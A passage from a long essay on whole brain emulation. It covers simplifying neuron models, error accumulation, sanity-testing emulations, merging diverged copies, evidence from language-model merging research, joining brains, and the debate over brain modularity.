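Some local replacements require an understanding of how cells work but not of how minds work. The standard equations for a nerve impulse, which Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952, take about 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a model that Eugene Izhikevich derived from these equations in 2003, which takes 13 operations. By Izhikevich's own count, his model reproduces 21 features of real neurons, while the original equations reproduce 19. He found it by analysing the mathematics of how a cell moves between rest and firing, without needing to know what any particular neuron is for.

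Izhikevich's figures leave out dendrites, though, which may do much of a neuron's computation in the cortex. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London measured how much. They stimulated the synapses of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, in many patterns. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the cell's output from the same inputs. They needed a network with seven layers to do this accurately, but only a single artificial unit for a simple integrate-and-fire neuron, like those in the fly model.

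*In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the Hebrew University brain research centre where the three work, puts the pyramidal cell's network at about 600 to 900 artificial neurons. Human cells may need more. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares models of human and rat neurons from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. At every network depth tried, predictions were less accurate for the human neuron, which has larger and more elaborate dendrites, than for the rat neuron.

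An owner who replaced every pyramidal cell with a simple spiking neuron would therefore probably change how the emulation behaved, and the small amount of computing in the second row of the table may not be enough for these cells. But ELSC says nobody yet knows how much of this complexity the brain uses. A replacement only has to match the old neuron on the inputs that neuron actually receives, which the owner of a working emulation could record, so a smaller network might be enough.

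The fitted networks also run much faster than the models they copy. For the pyramidal cell, the speedup is about 2,000 times, according to a summary on Numenta's discussion forum. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* (Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan, 2022) reports speedups of orders of magnitude for simulating many cells together.

These speeds may overstate the reduction in computation for a whole brain. The most successful network that Oláh and colleagues tested has 1.95 million adjustable numbers. If it uses each number once to predict the next millisecond, it performs about two million multiplications. A Hodgkin–Huxley cell with 10,000 compartments needs 12 million operations for the same millisecond, so the network would reduce the computation by a factor of six at most. Much of the measured speedup probably comes from hardware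 that suits artificial networks, and a brain emulation designed for its own hardware might already have that advantage.

Leaving out chemistry may save more computing power. In Sandberg and Bostrom's table, a model without metabolites needs a thousandth as much as one with them. About 200 kinds of molecule help change the strength of a synapse, but much of this machinery may be redundant, with several mechanisms doing the same few jobs. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very likely that models with a handful of variables per synapse would reproduce most of what experimenters have observed. An owner could test such a model on individual synapses by checking that it strengthens and weakens them as the full chemistry does.

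### How small errors build up

A replacement neuron will never match the old one perfectly, and its errors affect other neurons, which send signals back to it. Suppose the new part adds an error of at most ε at each step, and any existing error is multiplied by L. After n steps, the total error is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). If L is 0.9, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 10ε, but if L is 1.1, the bound reaches about 138,000ε after 100 steps. A one-step test measures only ε, so it can't show whether errors will fade or grow.

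Oláh and colleagues saw this problem in single cells. They trained five kinds of network to predict a simple model neuron's voltage one millisecond ahead, given the previous 64 milliseconds of voltage and input. For a version of the neuron that never fired, four of the five made similarly small errors. But when they let each network run on its own predictions, one of those four gave the worst results of all five.

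When the neuron could fire, only one design worked. It combined two kinds of network and accounted for 79% of the variation in voltage, while each of the others accounted for less than 5%. It also stayed accurate throughout a 25-second run, so errors don't always build up. But 16% of the spikes it produced were not in the original, and it missed 9% of the original's spikes.

An emulation doesn't need to match every spike, as long as its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. But a simpler replacement's errors may not behave like noise. If a neuron has 10,000 inputs with independent random errors, most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically about 100 times the size of a single error. If the inputs all come from the same faulty model and their errors are in the same direction, the total is 10,000 times the size of a single error.

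The successful network had this kind of bias. It fired at −58.0 millivolts, while the neuron it was copying fired at −56.6, so it was slightly too excitable. When Oláh and colleagues varied the strength of its inputs, it caught 91% of the real spikes, but 31% of the spikes it produced were false. These averages imply that it fired about 30% too often. A cortex full of such cells could behave very differently from the original, even though each cell's voltage trace looks convincing.

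The remedy is to test larger and larger pieces. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest keeping a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution and finding out how far a less detailed one can depart from it before the effects become noticeable. An owner could run the detailed version of a brain region several times with different random noise to see how much its activity varies, then check whether the less detailed version stays within that range. The owner still doesn't need to know what the region does, but must choose which features of its activity to compare, and without that knowledge may leave out the one that matters.

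Chemical processes inside neurons take anything from less than a millisecond to weeks, so a test lasting 25 seconds will miss most of the slow ones. A neuron may also respond differently as its chemistry changes, but a network trained on its earlier behaviour won't change with it unless the network models that chemistry too. When Oláh and colleagues altered the cell's potassium channels, they had to retrain part of their network for ten minutes to match the change. In the original model, they only had to shift the voltage at which the channels open.

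### What a sanity check would miss

Hanson's companies would check whether the whole emulation stayed sane, presumably by talking to it and giving it work. This would catch gross failures, but a short interview might miss the loss of long-term memory. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation whose synapses never changed would be severely confused and unable to form lasting memories. But an emulation with a faulty learning rule might remember a conversation for an hour and forget it by the next day.

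Faults that take a long time to appear are expensive to find. Yudkowsky warned that emulations might all end up "slowly going insane in the same way", though he was describing emulations in general rather than cheaper ones. If a fault takes ten years of experienced time to appear, the owner has to run at least one copy for that long, because running a thousand copies for a few days each will not reveal it. Running the copy faster reveals the fault sooner, but the test costs just as much if cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson assumes. Before the test ends, the owner may have sold a million copies with the same fault.

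An emulation can also be sane without being the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a model that shows the full range of normal human behaviour from one that resembles a particular brain more than any other. A sanity check tests mainly for the first. A trimmed emulation might be calm and competent but have lost its sense of humour or its memories of school. The person who agreed to the scan would probably care about that loss, even if an employer didn't.

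Carl Shulman, who also commented on Hanson's post, described more thorough checks. In his scenario, a government with a lead in emulation tests copies to destruction, examines their digital brains directly, and regularly restores them from older files. Earlier versions of an emulation check how each modification affected later versions' values. A friend or a former self would notice more than a stranger with a questionnaire, but would still have to wait for slow faults to appear.

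Failed tests would also harm somebody. Yudkowsky called the process Hanson described completely unethical because it would involve torturing and killing people. Hanson answered that he didn't find it obviously wrong to try shortcuts on a willing volunteer or on oneself. Testing single neurons first would avoid some of the harm, since a bad replacement would fail before becoming part of anyone's mind.

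### Savings that change the computation

Local replacement can save only a limited amount of computing, because most of the computing goes into synapses or compartments, and a simpler neuron still has to handle the signals arriving at each of its synapses. To use far less computing than spiking neurons require, an owner would have to simulate fewer things. The model in the table that needs the least computing replaces 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁸ groups and tracks only each group's average activity. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) describes even coarser models, in which one equation covers hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons. These run on an ordinary desktop computer.

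An owner could check that a group of neurons has the same average firing as the original, but two patterns with the same average can involve different neurons and might represent different memories. To know whether that difference is safe to discard, the owner has to know how the group stores and uses information. John Fiala, one of the workshop's participants, thought that capturing an individual brain would probably take at least the detail of spiking neurons.

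This may be why savings would come easily at first and then become scarce, as Hanson expected. His reply to Yudkowsky's first objection works as long as the savings come from surplus detail, because removing that detail takes knowledge of cells and a lot of testing, but no theory of thought. Nobody has shown that removing it would save a thousandfold in a human brain, and the work on pyramidal cells suggests that some neurons would be hard to simplify. Yudkowsky is right that once the surplus detail is gone, an owner who wanted further savings would have to understand the emulation or guess.

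His second objection also fails against local replacement. A new part passes the test only if it does what the old one did, so even replacing every part perfectly would produce the same mind. It could run faster or in more copies for the same money, but it would be no better at thinking.

The objection still applies where leaving out detail changes the computation. An owner who makes such changes without understanding them can judge them only by how the whole emulation behaves. The owner could look for improvements in the same way, by keeping the changes that make the emulation better at its job instead of those that merely leave it sane. Improvements may be much rarer than harmless cuts, but a company already trying "multitudes of ways to cut corners" would have the equipment to look for them.

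## Merging two minds into one

If Hanson's plumber could merge his thousand copies after their two-hour shift, he would have the experience of a thousand jobs instead of one. How hard merging is depends on which emulations their owner wants to merge.

Diverged copies began as the same file, so neuron 5,000,000 in one corresponds to neuron 5,000,000 in the other, and a program can compare the two copies synapse by synapse. The brains of two different people have no such correspondence. They contain different numbers of neurons, and nobody knows which neuron in one, if any, has the same function as a given neuron in the other.

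Hanson rules out merging in the early era he describes. A commenter on his blog, Overcoming Bias, also expects it to be infeasible at first, for an unknown length of time, but adds that many highly motivated emulations would be working on the problem.

### Adding up what two copies learned

The obvious way to merge copies is to work out what has changed in each since they were copied and apply both sets of changes to the original. Messick (2010), in *Copying and merging awareness*, a mailing list post, proposes this. The owner saves a snapshot of the brain at the moment of copying, and each copy keeps a record of how it comes to differ from the snapshot. Later the owner applies both records to the snapshot. For a single synapse, the simplest version of this is

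w = w₀ + (w_A − w₀) + (w_B − w₀)

where w₀ is the synapse's weight in the snapshot and w_A and w_B are its weights in the two copies.

Suppose a neuron fires when its total input reaches 1.0. It has two inputs, each with a weight of 0.4, so it doesn't fire even when both are on. Two copies of the neuron separately learn to fire when both inputs are on, each by raising the first weight to 0.7. The total is now 1.1 with both inputs on and 0.7 with only the first, so each copy fires only when both are on. But the formula adds both changes to the original weight, which makes the merged neuron's first weight 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.0. The merged neuron therefore fires when only the first input is on, an error that neither copy makes.

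This happens because the formula counts the same lesson twice. With a thousand plumbers who had all learned the same thing, it would raise the weight to 300.4. A single brain that had both copies' experiences in sequence would not make this mistake, because the neuron would already be responding correctly when the second lesson came, leaving nothing to learn.

The formula works when the copies learn different things that don't interfere. Suppose copy A learns to fire on the first input alone by raising that input's weight to 1.0, and copy B does the same with the second input. The formula gives the merged neuron a weight of 1.0 on each input, so it fires on either one and keeps what both copies learned.

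Averaging the copies would fix the first example, since the average of 0.7 and 0.7 is 0.7. But in the second example, averaging gives two weights of 0.7, so the neuron fires on neither input alone and both lessons are lost. The loss gets worse with more copies. If only one plumber in a thousand has learned something, averaging shrinks that change to a thousandth of its size.

An owner could try a cleverer rule, such as keeping whichever copy's change is larger, which gets both examples right. But in some cases no rule for setting the weights can work. Suppose a neuron fires when the weights of its active inputs total at least 1, and it has four inputs with weights of 0.3. Copy A learns to fire when inputs 1 and 2 are on together, by raising both weights to 0.5, and copy B does the same with inputs 3 and 4. The merged neuron should fire for either pair but stay silent, as both copies do, when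 only inputs 1 and 3 are on, or only 2 and 4. To fire for the right pairs, it needs w₁ + w₂ and w₃ + w₄ each to be at least 1, so the four weights must total at least 2. But to stay silent for the wrong pairs, it needs w₁ + w₃ and w₂ + w₄ each to be less than 1, so the total must also be less than 2. The merged brain would need another neuron to do what both copies learned, and combining weights doesn't add neurons.

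### Why time apart matters

Copies that separated an hour ago have changed few synapses, and most of their changes will be in different places. The more they learn afterwards, the greater the risk that their changes will interfere with each other.

A rough calculation shows how fast the interference grows as the copies learn more. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs and each experience switches on 100 of them at random. Learning from an experience adds a small amount, d, to the weight of each active input, so the neuron's total input is 100d higher when the experience recurs. Two random sets of 100 inputs share one input on average. If copy B has learned one thing, merging shifts the neuron's input for something copy A learned by about d, which is 1% of the effect of A's own learning. If B has learned a hundred things, the shift is about as large as the effect of A's own learning. If half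 of B's lessons lower the weights, most of the shifts cancel, and it takes about 5,000 lessons for the typical shift to become that large.

A brain that learns everything in sequence has these overlaps too, but it can correct the errors they cause as it learns, whereas the merged brain gets all of those errors at once.

Changes in one part of the brain can also make changes elsewhere useless. Suppose copy A learns to use the signals from a certain neuron in a new way, while copy B's learning alters that neuron's inputs so that it responds to different things. In a merged brain with both changes, A's new connections act on signals that no longer represent what they did in A.

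Merging is harder when synapses form or disappear. Messick writes that lasting memories may require extra synapses between neurons as well as stronger ones. If only one copy has grown a particular synapse, the formula can treat its weight in the snapshot as zero and keep it. But if both copies have grown a synapse between the same two neurons, at slightly different points on the dendrite, it is hard to determine whether these store the same lesson or two different ones. If a synapse had a weight of 0.3 in the snapshot, and one copy raised it to 0.5 while the other lost it, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.2. The merged brain then has a weaker connection than the original, even though one copy had strengthened it.

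Some disagreements between copies cannot be merged correctly without understanding the beliefs involved. If one copy has come to trust a colleague and the other has caught the same colleague stealing, the merged person should probably distrust the colleague. To get this right, the owner would have to find the two beliefs and judge the evidence behind them, but cannot read either from the weights of an opaque emulation.

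Messick suggests that the copies could avoid much of this by keeping their momentary activity separate but updating one shared set of synapses as they run. In the first example, copy A would raise the weight to 0.7, and copy B would then find that the neuron already responded correctly. Each copy would remember what the other had done. But they would have to communicate constantly, which would be awkward if they ran at very different speeds or in different cities. Each would also find its brain changing because of experiences it had not had. Nobody knows whether a mind could stay sane under these conditions.

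An owner could also record everything one copy saw and felt and play it to the other, which would learn from it in the ordinary way. After every two-hour shift, the surviving plumber would have to sit through 1,998 hours of the others' work, or 83 days without a break. This would take about as much computing as the jobs themselves.

Messick also hopes to merge the activity that makes up awareness at a given moment, so that a person who remembered one stream of action would then remember two. He admits that the method may depend on how the brain produces awareness. An owner who cares only about lasting knowledge could skip this step. Messick also imagines sending a copy to do dull work and keeping its new skill with only the briefest impression of the boredom. That would require knowing which changes store the skill and which store the boredom, and nobody knows this for an opaque emulation.

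If merging fails, the owner can still limit how far copies drift apart. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman suggests that copies could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their experiences change their values. This keeps the group united but loses what each copy has learned.

### What happens when engineers merge artificial networks

Engineers have merged artificial neural networks many times, and the results are the nearest thing to an experiment on merging copies of an emulation. Writers on emulation have made little use of them, and Messick and others who proposed ways to merge minds wrote before most of this work existed. The closest comparison is in *Merging*, an encyclopedia entry for the science-fiction setting Orion's Arm, written by Anders Sandberg and later updated by Steve Bowers. According to the entry, copies lose their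 one-to-one correspondence as they diverge, and averaging them or overlaying one neural net on another doesn't create a viable person. The entry is fiction and offers no evidence, but the experiments on artificial networks mostly support its warning.

Researchers first averaged networks to save money. Combining the answers of several networks often gives a better result than any one answer, but every network has to run. Averaging their weights instead produces a single network that costs no more to run than one of the originals. According to slides from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, this idea goes back to a 1996 paper by Utans. A 2018 method averaged the weights of versions of a network saved at different points in one training run.

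Later work merged networks that had learned different things. Engineers make several copies of a language model and fine-tune each one, or train it further on a narrower task. They then subtract the original weights from each copy's weights to get a "task vector", and add some combination of the task vectors to the original. This is Messick's proposal, usually with the changes scaled down to keep the total from growing too large. Dividing each change by the number of copies and adding them all gives exactly the same result as averaging the copies' weights.

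Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, tested how well this works. They fine-tuned eight copies of each of several language models, each copy for a different standard test of language understanding, then merged all eight using five methods. The table shows the results of simple averaging for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights.

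| Test | What the model has to decide | Specialised copy, % correct | Merged model, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | whether a comment on a film is favourable | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| RTE | whether one text implies another | 89.9 | 88.1 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 90.8 | 86.1 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 95.3 | 88.3 |
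| MRPC | whether two sentences mean the same | 88.0 | 74.0 |
| QQP | whether two questions ask the same thing | 88.0 | 63.2 |
| WNLI | what a pronoun refers to | 78.9 | 19.7 |

The merged model kept most of its skill on five of the tests and lost a lot on the other three. WNLI's questions have yes-or-no answers, so 19.7% is far worse than guessing. On QQP, all five methods scored exactly 63.2%, which suggests that the merged model gave the same answer every time. The high scores slightly overstate how much skill survived merging, because the original model could probably do some of these tests before its copies were trained, and merging may not have put that skill at risk.

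Changing the method did not help much. Four of the five methods did about equally well on average, and the fifth, DARE, did much worse on several models, reducing two scores to zero with Qwen2.5-7B. Larger models did not reliably do better. When Cao and colleagues averaged copies, the average loss rose from 14% to 19% between the smallest and largest Qwen models, but fell from 29% to 20% in another family, T5.

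These eight tests might have been an unlucky combination, so Cao and colleagues also took 64 copies of another model, Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on a wide range of tasks, and merged them in 25 random groups of eight. In two-thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its score. Only one group stayed within 10% of its original performance.

### Predicting which copies will merge

An obvious way to predict whether two copies could be merged safely is to count the synapses they changed in opposite directions. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 2023 work on a method called TIES showed that averaging opposite changes in two AI models can cancel out what both learned. TIES is designed to resolve these conflicts before merging the models.

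But in Cao and colleagues' tests, conflicts between weights predicted little. They merged the eight Qwen2.5-3B copies in all 28 possible pairs and compared the losses with four measures of conflict, including the share of weights that had moved in opposite directions. None had a statistically significant correlation with the loss. They then gave the copies the same inputs and measured how differently their last layers responded. For four of the five merging methods, the copies that responded most differently also merged worst. This evidence is weaker than 28 independent pairs would provide, because the pairs come from only eight copies. Still, the measure helped them choose which tasks to merge. In one group of eight, one task lost 71% of its score after merging. When they replaced it with tasks whose copies responded more like the others, the worst loss in the group fell to 18% or 19%.

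The owner of an emulation that nobody understands can show two copies of an emulated plumber the same thousand scenes and compare the activity of every neuron without knowing what any of them does.

Cao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. If two copies respond to the same input with patterns of activity a distance D apart, any merged network's pattern must be at least D/2 away from one of them, so the squared error is at least D²/4. They treat this as a fundamental limit on merging, but it applies only if the merged network has to imitate both copies on the same input. A merged plumber faced with a burst boiler should respond like the copy that has repaired one, and has no reason to imitate the copy that hasn't.

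Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about weights. They measured interference by how much the copies' changes differ. If two copies both raise a weight by 0.3, the interference is zero and averaging keeps the change, but if one raises it by 0.3 and the other lowers it by 0.3, averaging wipes out both changes. They combined this measure with how strongly the merger applies the changes to get a score they could calculate before merging. They tested the score on 22 mergers of models from four families. The five destructive mergers, in which plain averaging left the model at least 14.4 points below the original or failed completely, were the only ones with scores above a certain threshold.

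This may not contradict Cao and colleagues, who found little use in comparing weights, because the two teams were predicting different things. Cao and colleagues measured how much skill the merged model lost compared with the specialised copies, while Lee and colleagues asked whether it became worse than the model that all the copies came from. A merged model could easily be much less skilled than the specialised copies but no worse than the original. Zhou and colleagues, also described in the 2026 survey, found that whether a model merges well depends on the method and on the other models it is merged with, so a measure that works in one set of experiments may not work in another.

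Lee and colleagues also devised a repair, PRISM, which needs no data or further training. It brought all five destructive mergers back to within measurement error of the original model. A similar result for an emulation would leave the merged plumber about as competent as the plumber who went to work that morning. The owner would have avoided the damage but might have gained nothing from the day's experience, and could have got the same result by restoring the morning's file.

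Another result suggests that the easiest mergers may be the least useful. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found in *Will it Merge?* that copies of a model merge better when the original model already knew their fine-tuning examples well. A plumber's copies that had spent the day changing washers might merge without trouble but add little, while a copy that had spent the day learning Portuguese would add much more and probably be harder to merge.

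### How far the comparison holds

Copies of an emulation might merge better than these networks. Each network had trained on one narrow task, usually unlike the others, while a thousand copies working as plumbers would have had similar experiences. A merged emulation would also keep learning, so it might correct some of its errors with practice, whereas Cao and colleagues tested their merged networks without further training.

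Merging brains could also go worse than merging the networks did. The networks kept the same connections throughout and changed only their weights, but a brain's wiring changes as well. Small errors may also build up in a merged brain, as they can when simplified neurons replace detailed ones. Tests of language understanding could miss some problems, because a merged person might answer every question correctly and still be confused about which of two conflicting memories was real. *Merging*, the Orion's Arm entry, imagines preventing this by labelling each memory with the copy it came from, which would be useful but would require finding the memories first.

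Tests of a merged emulation would need to check whether it can combine the copies' skills, as well as whether it retains each one. The survey recommends both tests for merged models. An owner who merges a copy that studied tax law with a copy that studied shipping presumably wants someone who can advise a shipping company on its taxes.

Trying to merge networks may produce some of the understanding that an emulation's owners lack. *Deep Model Merging* (2024), an earlier survey, gives the example of two language models trained on different languages. An engineer merging them might want to separate the weights that hold knowledge of one language from those used for general reasoning. Methods for keeping the two models from interfering with each other therefore also show which parts of a network do what. If the same happened with emulations, owners would gradually understand their emulations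 better as they became good at merging them.

### Two people with no matching neurons

The methods so far rely on the copies having a common origin. The weights of two different people can't be combined this way, because they have no common starting weights w₀ and there is no way to match one person's synapses to the other's.

Artificial networks have a simple version of this problem. Suppose two engineers each train a small network with the same design to recognise shapes. In one network, the first neuron in a certain layer learns to detect vertical lines and the second learns to detect horizontal lines. In the other network, the order is reversed. Both networks work, but if someone averages them, each of the two neurons in the result detects a muddle of vertical and horizontal lines. Swapping the two neurons in one network, along with all their connections, would line it up with the other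 without changing what it does. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, which is too many to try, so engineers have to match neurons by how they respond or how they are connected. *Deep Model Merging* describes this kind of alignment as one way to avoid destroying information in a merger.

An owner of two emulations could start the same way, by showing both the same pictures and pairing the neurons that respond alike. But two brains differ by more than the order of their neurons. The toy networks had the same number of neurons and learned from similar shapes, so most neurons in one probably had a counterpart in the other. A person who has never played chess may have no counterpart for a chess player's neuron that responds to a particular opening. The owner also should not average the neurons that respond to one person's grandmother with those that respond to the other's.

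In the Orion's Arm entry, superhuman minds do the merging by examining all the memories and skills of both people and composing a new mind that includes them. This would require an understanding of thought that the owner of an opaque emulation lacks.

### Joining brains instead of combining weights

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, propose avoiding the matching problem by connecting two brains as they are and letting them learn to use each other's signals. Eventually, each mind would have access to anything the other could consciously remember.

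Sotala and Valpola model the merging of minds on the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connects the two hemispheres of the brain. They say that cutting it, which surgeons usually do to treat epilepsy, produces two minds, each with its own knowledge, preferences and attention. They reason that connecting two brains would do the opposite and turn two minds into one. They guess that this would take at least millions of connections, which would be very hard to make between living brains, since the electrode arrays they cite from 2006 had only 96 electrodes. Emulations largely avoid this problem, because if two of them run on the same computer, connecting a neuron in one to a neuron in the other may be no different from adding a connection within a single emulation.

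Sotala and Valpola mostly discuss a less direct route, in which each person first gets an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain. The brain would gradually learn to work with it, and people could then connect their extensions to one another. Sotala and Valpola make three assumptions about the cortex, the brain's outer layer, that would matter just as much for joining two emulations directly.

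Their first assumption is that the whole cortex uses variations of one basic procedure, so any part of it can learn to handle any kind of information. They point to experiments in which surgeons redirected visual signals to the hearing area of a young animal's cortex, and that area developed visual responses. Adults can also learn to see, to a limited extent, through a device that presses patterns from a camera onto the tongue. And when researchers gave mice a gene for an extra light-sensitive pigment, the mice learned to distinguish new colours.

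For their second assumption, which concerns attention, Sotala and Valpola rely on a theory called biased competition. In this theory, each area of the cortex often has several possible interpretations of its input, and signals from other areas help decide which one wins. Suppose Albert hears a word that could be "pear" or "pair" while Bob is looking at a bowl of fruit. If their brains are properly connected, activity in Bob's visual cortex could tip Albert's brain towards "pear". When enough areas support each other in this way, they all represent the same thing at once, and the theory holds that this is what attention is. Two connected brains that followed the same rules would tend to settle on a single object of attention.

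Before the connection could work, Albert's brain would have to learn that a certain pattern in Bob's brain usually goes with pears. It could learn this only by experiencing pears at the same time as Bob. Sotala and Valpola expect a brain to take at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with an exocortex. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would complete a year of this learning in less than nine hours, but without reducing the computing needed.

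Sotala and Valpola's third assumption is that the cortex can move knowledge from one area to another. Long-term memories form in the hippocampus and gradually become established in the cortex. Some mammals sleep with one hemisphere at a time, and they cite evidence that the sleeping half does not remember what happened while it slept until both halves have been awake together. They also mention a man who lost much of his brain so gradually that the remaining cortex compensated.

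This approach suits an emulation that nobody understands well, because the builders only need to add connections and let the emulation learn what the signals mean through its own learning rules. They don't have to match neurons, find memories or understand how either brain represents a pear.

The evidence from the hemispheres is much weaker for joining than for splitting, however. The two halves of a brain grow up together, connected from early in life, and receive signals from the same body. Cutting their connection shows how much it mattered, but it doesn't show that two adult brains could grow a similar one. "Split and merge", an uploading proposal by the Japanese neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe, also begins by dividing the hemispheres, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes it. Even in that proposal, the hemisphere to be joined to a new one has been connected to another before.

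The evidence about flexibility has a similar weakness. The most dramatic experiments used young animals, and Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that the adult cortex is less adaptable. An adult who loses the area for colour vision may never see colours again, whereas a child with the same injury would probably recover the ability. Learning to see with the tongue also seems easier than learning to use another person's thoughts. The user can move the camera to explore how its signals regularly relate to the world, but the signals from Bob's memory of his wedding have no such relationship to anything in Albert's experience.

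An owner might be able to make an emulation's cortex more adaptable, perhaps by restoring whatever made it flexible in childhood. But this might make it easier for the connection to overwrite what the adult already knew.

Joining copies of one person should be easier than joining emulations of different people, because the owner can connect each neuron to its exact counterpart and the two brains will respond to most things in nearly the same way. Copies that had separated only that morning might need very little time to learn each other's signals. Joining two brains could also preserve knowledge that adding or averaging their weights would destroy, since each brain keeps its own synapses.

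A merged network needs only as much computing power as one network, but two joined brains need as much as two. Joining all thousand plumbers at the end of the shift would therefore produce a mind that needs a thousand times the computing power of the original until the knowledge had moved into one brain. Sotala and Valpola think the knowledge would move, but they list how much of it would, and how easily, among the open questions.

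Joining is therefore more attractive for a few people with very different knowledge than for many copies with similar knowledge. Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist and a physicist. Their subjects may be connected in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both could notice, and neither person would know which parts of their own subject to explain to the other. *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, a 2009 mailing list post, argues that competition would push emulations to share information in this way, because groups that process information faster would do better.

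Two merging minds would bring their values as well as their knowledge. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that join because both want to promote communism, and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. They might then want to separate, but this would probably be harder than joining, because each brain would have spent months adjusting its synapses to signals from the other. Sotala and Valpola do not know whether joined minds would eventually be unable to split without serious damage to both.

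## Removing, reusing and exchanging parts of a brain

Joining two whole brains is an awkward way to share one skill. Someone who wants a colleague's ear for music would probably prefer to get it without the colleague's political views and childhood memories. But Hanson assumes that in his early era nobody can take out the part of an emulation that handles music and use it alone.

An owner who wanted to try would have to find the part, learn which signals enter and leave it, and supply whatever the rest of the brain had supplied.

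### What the music part would need

The owner could search by silencing a different region in each of many copies and asking every copy to sing. Shiu and colleagues used a similar method to find neurons that control feeding in their fly model. But a copy might fail to sing because it had lost its sense of melody, or because it could no longer hear, control its throat or understand the request. A region that matters might also look unimportant because another region can do its job. More tests would settle many of these cases, but the owner could end up with a long list of regions that all do other things as well. Hanson seems to expect this. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with him (2016), he thinks the brain has many modules with differing structures and that a single task may use many of them.

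The owner of an emulation can draw a boundary around any group of its neurons, list every synapse that crosses the boundary, and record the signals that pass through each one. Interpreting those signals is harder. For example, a nerve fibre that fires whenever the emulation hears a flute might carry information about the note's pitch, its loudness or how much the emulation likes flutes.

The hardest requirement is to replace the rest of the brain. Suppose the owner records everything that enters the music part while the emulation sings "Happy Birthday", then runs the part alone and plays the recording back to it. If the part starts in the same state, it will produce "Happy Birthday" again. For any other song, the owner needs the signals that the rest of the brain would have sent. These depend partly on what the music part does, because a singer who hears a flat note corrects it, and a recording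 can't change in response. Only the rest of the emulation is sure to produce the right signals in every situation, but running that as well means running the whole brain.

This would matter much less if the part exchanged only a few simple signals with its surroundings, because an engineer could then imitate them. So the owner's chances depend on how modular brains are.

### The argument over modularity

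In his June 2016 exchange with Hanson, Smigrodzki cited brain–machine interfaces as evidence that the brain is modular. In a typical interface, electrodes in the brain's movement areas detect neurons firing, and software translates the signals into movement of a robotic arm or a paralysed limb. Smigrodzki reasoned that if a few hundred electrodes could bypass so much of the nervous system, people with access to every cell of an emulation could divide it far more finely. He thought they could keep someone's most important memories and attitudes and discard the "cruft".

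Hanson dismissed this as a single example. He also doubted that all parts of a brain use the same "language". If they don't, someone who had learned to read one part might have to start again with the next.

Hanson is right that the interface proves little. It leaves out the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and does a rough version of its job in software, whereas Hanson's example requires an owner to keep one part and leave out everything else. Most such interfaces have also relied on the brain to figure out how to deal with them, according to Brent Roeder of Wake Forest, quoted in Physics World's *neural prosthetic aims to boost memory*. When a patient learns to move a robotic arm, this may show that the brain adapts well to a missing part rather than that the part was easy to separate.

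Hanson has also argued for modularity. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, he responds to a physicist who doubts that evolution produces tidy designs. He says evolution has gained from modularity, since "Organs exist" and cells form modules with distinct functions. He needs this to claim that an emulation can ignore most of a cell's physics. The two positions are compatible if brains are modular at the scale of cells but not at the scale of abilities. This seems plausible, because a neuron has a membrane around it and communicates in a limited number of ways, while an ability such as a sense of melody has no comparable boundary.

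Three months before that exchange, Smigrodzki (2016) had made a narrower claim in another mailing list thread, *sciam blog article*. He called the midbrain and everything below it "spaghetti-like" and said that only the cortex and parts of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath it, were highly modular. He thought these parts probably ran one fairly uniform algorithm throughout. But a system made of similar units may still be hard to take apart. A spreadsheet consists of identical cells, but nobody can cut out the forty that calculate tax and use them elsewhere if they refer to a thousand others. A uniform cortex would help somebody who wanted to simulate more cortex, but it would help much less with removing a learned skill, which depends on the particular weights and connections a person has acquired.

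Hanson accepted that simple parts might make up much of the brain, but thought the small remainder could still be very hard to replace. His blog post *How Good 99% Brains?* compares a brain region's volume to the computing resources a piece of software uses, which may have little to do with how many lines of code it has. The quarter of the brain that is easiest to understand might correspond to 1% of the code or less. Smigrodzki answered that the tangled regions mostly deal with the gut and similar matters and aren't important for being smart.

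An owner who extracts a piece of cortex can't ignore those regions, though somebody designing an AI may be able to. A small brainstem injury can put a person with an undamaged cortex into a coma. The extracted piece would need the brainstem's signals, or a good imitation of them, to do anything musical.

### Losing half a brain

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Most of these children can walk afterwards, although the hand on the opposite side of the body usually stays weak and they lose half of their field of vision. Many also learn or regain speech after losing the left hemisphere, which does most language processing in most people. An adult who loses the left hemisphere is much less likely to recover normal speech.

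So a young child's language doesn't depend on one particular piece of cortex, though by adulthood it has largely settled in one place. An emulation would usually be a copy of an adult brain, which has more specialised parts to find but copes less well without them. The operations make children's brains look somewhat more adaptable than they are, because the diseased hemisphere may have stopped doing much of its work years before surgery.

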